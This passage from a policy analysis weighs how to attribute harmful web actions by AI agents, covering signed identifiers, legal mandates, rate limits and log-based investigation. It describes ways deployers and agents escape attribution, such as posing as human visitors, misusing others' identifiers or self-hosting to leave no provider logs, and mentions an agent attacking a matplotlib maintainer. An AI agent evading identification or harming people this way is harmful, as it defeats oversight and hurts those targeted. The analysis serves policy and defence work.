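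Suppose two such companies send 550,000 of a million agent requests but only 20 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If both start signing all their requests, signed requests rise from zero to 55% of traffic, while *c* rises from zero to 2%. With the other values unchanged, the share of correct attributions increases from 80.0% to 80.4%.

Measuring coverage on pages where agents can do damage would be more informative. Requests to login pages from AI agents and other AI tools rose eightfold in six months, according to figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection, in Rijo (2026), *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. The share of confirmed abuse cases in which the agent had presented a valid identifier would be an even better measure.

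Wider adoption of identifiers can also lower *r* and *p*, because the deployers who still avoid them may be those who try hardest to hide. Suppose careless deployers cause 500 harmful actions and hiding deployers cause another 500. Investigators correctly link 80% of the first group's actions at 90% precision, but only 40% of the second group's at 70% precision. Without identifiers, they make 600 correct attributions and 130 wrong ones, so *r* is 60% overall.

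Suppose every careless deployer adopts identifiers and nobody in the other group does. If *r* stayed at 60%, there would be 795 correct attributions. But *r* would fall because record linkage would now handle only the difficult cases, so the actual number would be 695. Identifiers would still improve attribution, but by only about half as much as the calculation with a constant *r* predicts.

Signing by some agents can also make other agents' unsigned requests easier to trace. If nine tenths of the sessions in a provider's log belonged to agents that always signed their requests, an investigator tracing an unsigned request could exclude those sessions and expect a tenth as many false candidates. This works only if those agents cannot send unsigned requests. Google, for example, signs only some of its agent's requests, so a missing signature does not rule out a Google agent.

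### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an independent survey of 30 prominent agents, found only one that signed its web requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check. Six used browser names like Chrome's and residential or local network addresses, which made them look like human visitors. For 21, the survey found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI.

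These are shares of products, so an agent with a few thousand users counts as much as one with millions. They are also somewhat out of date, since Amazon and Google have both begun signing requests. In October 2026 a DataDome researcher noticed that Meta had started signing some requests from Muse, its personal assistant, without announcing it. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, quotes the researcher as saying that only a "relatively small number" of Meta's requests were signed, but gives no percentage. The researcher, whose company sells software that recognises agents by other signs, concluded that websites still needed such software.

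The most specific figure for agents' visits also comes from a vendor, the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs. It reported that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Stojan (2026) adds in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that the sessions classed as legitimate made up 77.4% of all the agent sessions the company saw. The overall share with a verified disclosure was therefore between 1.8%, if none of the other sessions had one, and 24%, if all of them did. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions carried an identifier.

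No one appears to have independently measured the share of agent requests with a valid signature or published an estimate of *c*, which is probably low. The 10% column in the table is therefore a better guide to the present than the 60% column, though it may still be too optimistic.

### Requiring identifiers by law

A deployer who leaves an agent unidentified saves some effort and keeps some privacy, but leaves most of the work of tracing it to other people. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of 14 problems that agents cause (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Deployers acting in their own interest will therefore adopt too few identifiers. Websites also have little reason to store identifiers while few agents carry them, and deployers have little reason to add them while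 few websites check. A legal requirement could get both sides to start at the same time.

Requiring identifiers by law would also make a missing identifier more significant. At present, most unidentified agents are harmless, so a website learns little from the omission. Under a legal requirement, a website could refuse any agent without an identifier, and a court could penalise the deployer for the omission even if nobody could prove who had caused a particular harm.

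*The 2025 AI Agent Index* supports some form of regulation, concluding that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed, because most agents lack safety evaluations, disclosure and identity verification. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but list agent identity standards among the gaps in current infrastructure. They argue that once agents interact with strangers on the open internet, the necessary controls increasingly depend on shared rules and public infrastructure that no single deployer can provide.

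A law could require identifiers for agents that move money but not for those that only read web pages. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests a similar principle, collecting more information when an agent's activity is riskier. Its example is the US futures regulator, which collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. The paper does not call for immediate adoption of such measures, though, and warns that governments and the companies hosting agents could use the information for excessive surveillance.

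China's internet regulator, in its 2026 guidance, called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, its declared capabilities and how it is deployed.

The main argument against requiring identifiers is that nobody has shown they work at scale. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was too early to assess whether the proposed systems would be effective or practical. They listed cost, integration with existing systems, and tampering or circumvention as problems to solve. Adoption has grown since then, but nobody appears to have tested whether it has led to more correct attributions.

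Researchers, companies and officials reached a similar position when they met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus report describes attribution through identity credentials as the area of agent infrastructure where opinion has converged most. It also says that compliance is uneven, that effectiveness depends on industry-wide adoption, and that adversaries can get around most methods of monitoring AI systems and agents. Its companion report on managing agents recommends combining several methods of identification.

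A law would reduce privacy immediately, whereas the improvement in attribution is uncertain, so a narrow requirement is easier to defend than a general one. It could apply first to companies that host agents for other people, since they can sign the requests themselves and already have customer accounts.

### Limiting unidentified agents

Websites can encourage agents to identify themselves without waiting for a law. For example, a shop could allow an identified agent 1,000 requests an hour and an unidentified one 20. Under the decision rule described earlier, the shop doesn't need to be very sure that a visitor is a harmful agent before slowing it down. The shop can also change the limits as soon as they cause problems. People who want to keep their agents anonymous still can, if they accept slower service.

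Identification can also protect customers from being restricted for one another's misconduct. When thousands of people use the same hosted agent, a website that sees only the company's signature may have to restrict all of them because one misbehaved. A new option, the Hashed User ID, lets a website act against a single account without learning who is behind it, so honest customers would have a reason to want the more specific identifier.

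The first difficulty is that many websites don't enforce any limits. DataDome tested 21,491 popular websites with ten automated visitors, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Only 2.4% had full protection. DataDome sells such protection, so its test may exaggerate the problem, but incentives that depend on websites to enforce limits will still be weak on many of them.

Websites also have to recognise unidentified agents, or deployers can escape the limits by passing their agents off as people. Xu and Li compared 12 people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent on shopping tasks. Their classifiers used 40 features that a website can observe and were right 95.8% of the time on average. A website that mistook 4.2% of its human visitors for agents would slow down 42,000 people in every million. The test is also too small to show how well the classifiers would recognise other agents.

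Rate limits work best against harm that takes many requests, such as mass sign-ups or spam. They would not have prevented the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, which took one blog post and a comment linking to it.

### Investigating without registration

Record linkage and searches of providers' logs can find deployers who would never register. They also don't require the many people whose agents do nothing wrong to identify themselves in advance. An investigator needs a specific harm to investigate, and often legal permission, before looking at anyone's records. Neither method depends on a new worldwide standard, because websites and model providers already keep logs for their own purposes.

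This argument is strong while harmful incidents are few and *c* is low. In the hypothetical calculation, record linkage accounts for 720 of the 819 correct attributions when coverage is 10%. A canary can further improve the chances of correct attribution if the agent is still active.

The privacy advantage of record linkage over identifiers is smaller than it first seems, because investigators need stored logs. If a government made providers keep detailed records of all model calls for a year, those records could reveal more than an identifier would. Investigations also take time and money, which a victim may not have.

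### Four kinds of deployer

The three policies affect deployers differently. A self-hosting deployer here means one who runs the model on their own hardware, whatever their intentions.

| Deployer | Legal requirement | Limits on unidentified agents | Investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Complies, at some cost to privacy | Identifies the agent to avoid the limits | Cooperates and can supply records |
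| Careless | Complies if the software does so by default | May not notice or care | Usually leaves plenty of evidence |
| Malicious | Ignores it or misuses someone else's identifier | Accepts the delay or passes as a person | Tries to leave little evidence |
| Self-hosting | Can comply, but no model provider can check | Can identify the agent if speed matters | Leaves no model provider's log |

Besides faster access, identifiers give an honest deployer some protection against impersonation. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes malicious bots that pose as trusted AI tools. A website that checks signatures can tell the real agent from the impostor. If someone accuses the deployer of an action that its agent did not take, the agent's signed requests may support the deployer's denial, but they cannot prove that the deployer had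 no second, unsigned agent.

For a careless deployer, the default settings matter most. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that platforms for building business agents generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with AI. A legal requirement would do more if it applied to the software makers, because a careless customer is unlikely to change settings. Stojan cites a research note, combining several vendor-sponsored surveys, which reports that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Issuing identifiers to such organisations would not help much until they stopped sharing accounts. Carelessness also raises *b*, because a key left in a public file is easy to steal.

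MJ Rathbun's deployer seems closest to this type, if the anonymous statement was true. A requirement would have helped the maintainer if OpenClaw had attached an identifier by default, the deployer had left it switched on, and GitHub had stored it. The deployer would not have had to do anything.

Neither a requirement nor an incentive will make a malicious deployer identify an agent honestly. They may still make abuse harder, because the deployer has to work more slowly, imitate a person or obtain someone else's identifier, and each of these can leave evidence. Investigation is the only one of the three policies designed for deployers who do not cooperate, but *r* and *p* will be at their lowest in this case. It is more likely to succeed if the deployer uses a commercial model, because the provider then has a record of the calls even if the account is in a false name.

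Self-hosting deployers include researchers, people who want to keep their data private, and criminals. They can register an agent and sign its requests like anyone else, but if they choose not to, an investigator has only the records of the affected services, internet companies and payment companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help with deployments that use enough computing power to stand out. That might catch someone who rents hardware to run thousands of agents, but it would miss a single agent on a home computer.
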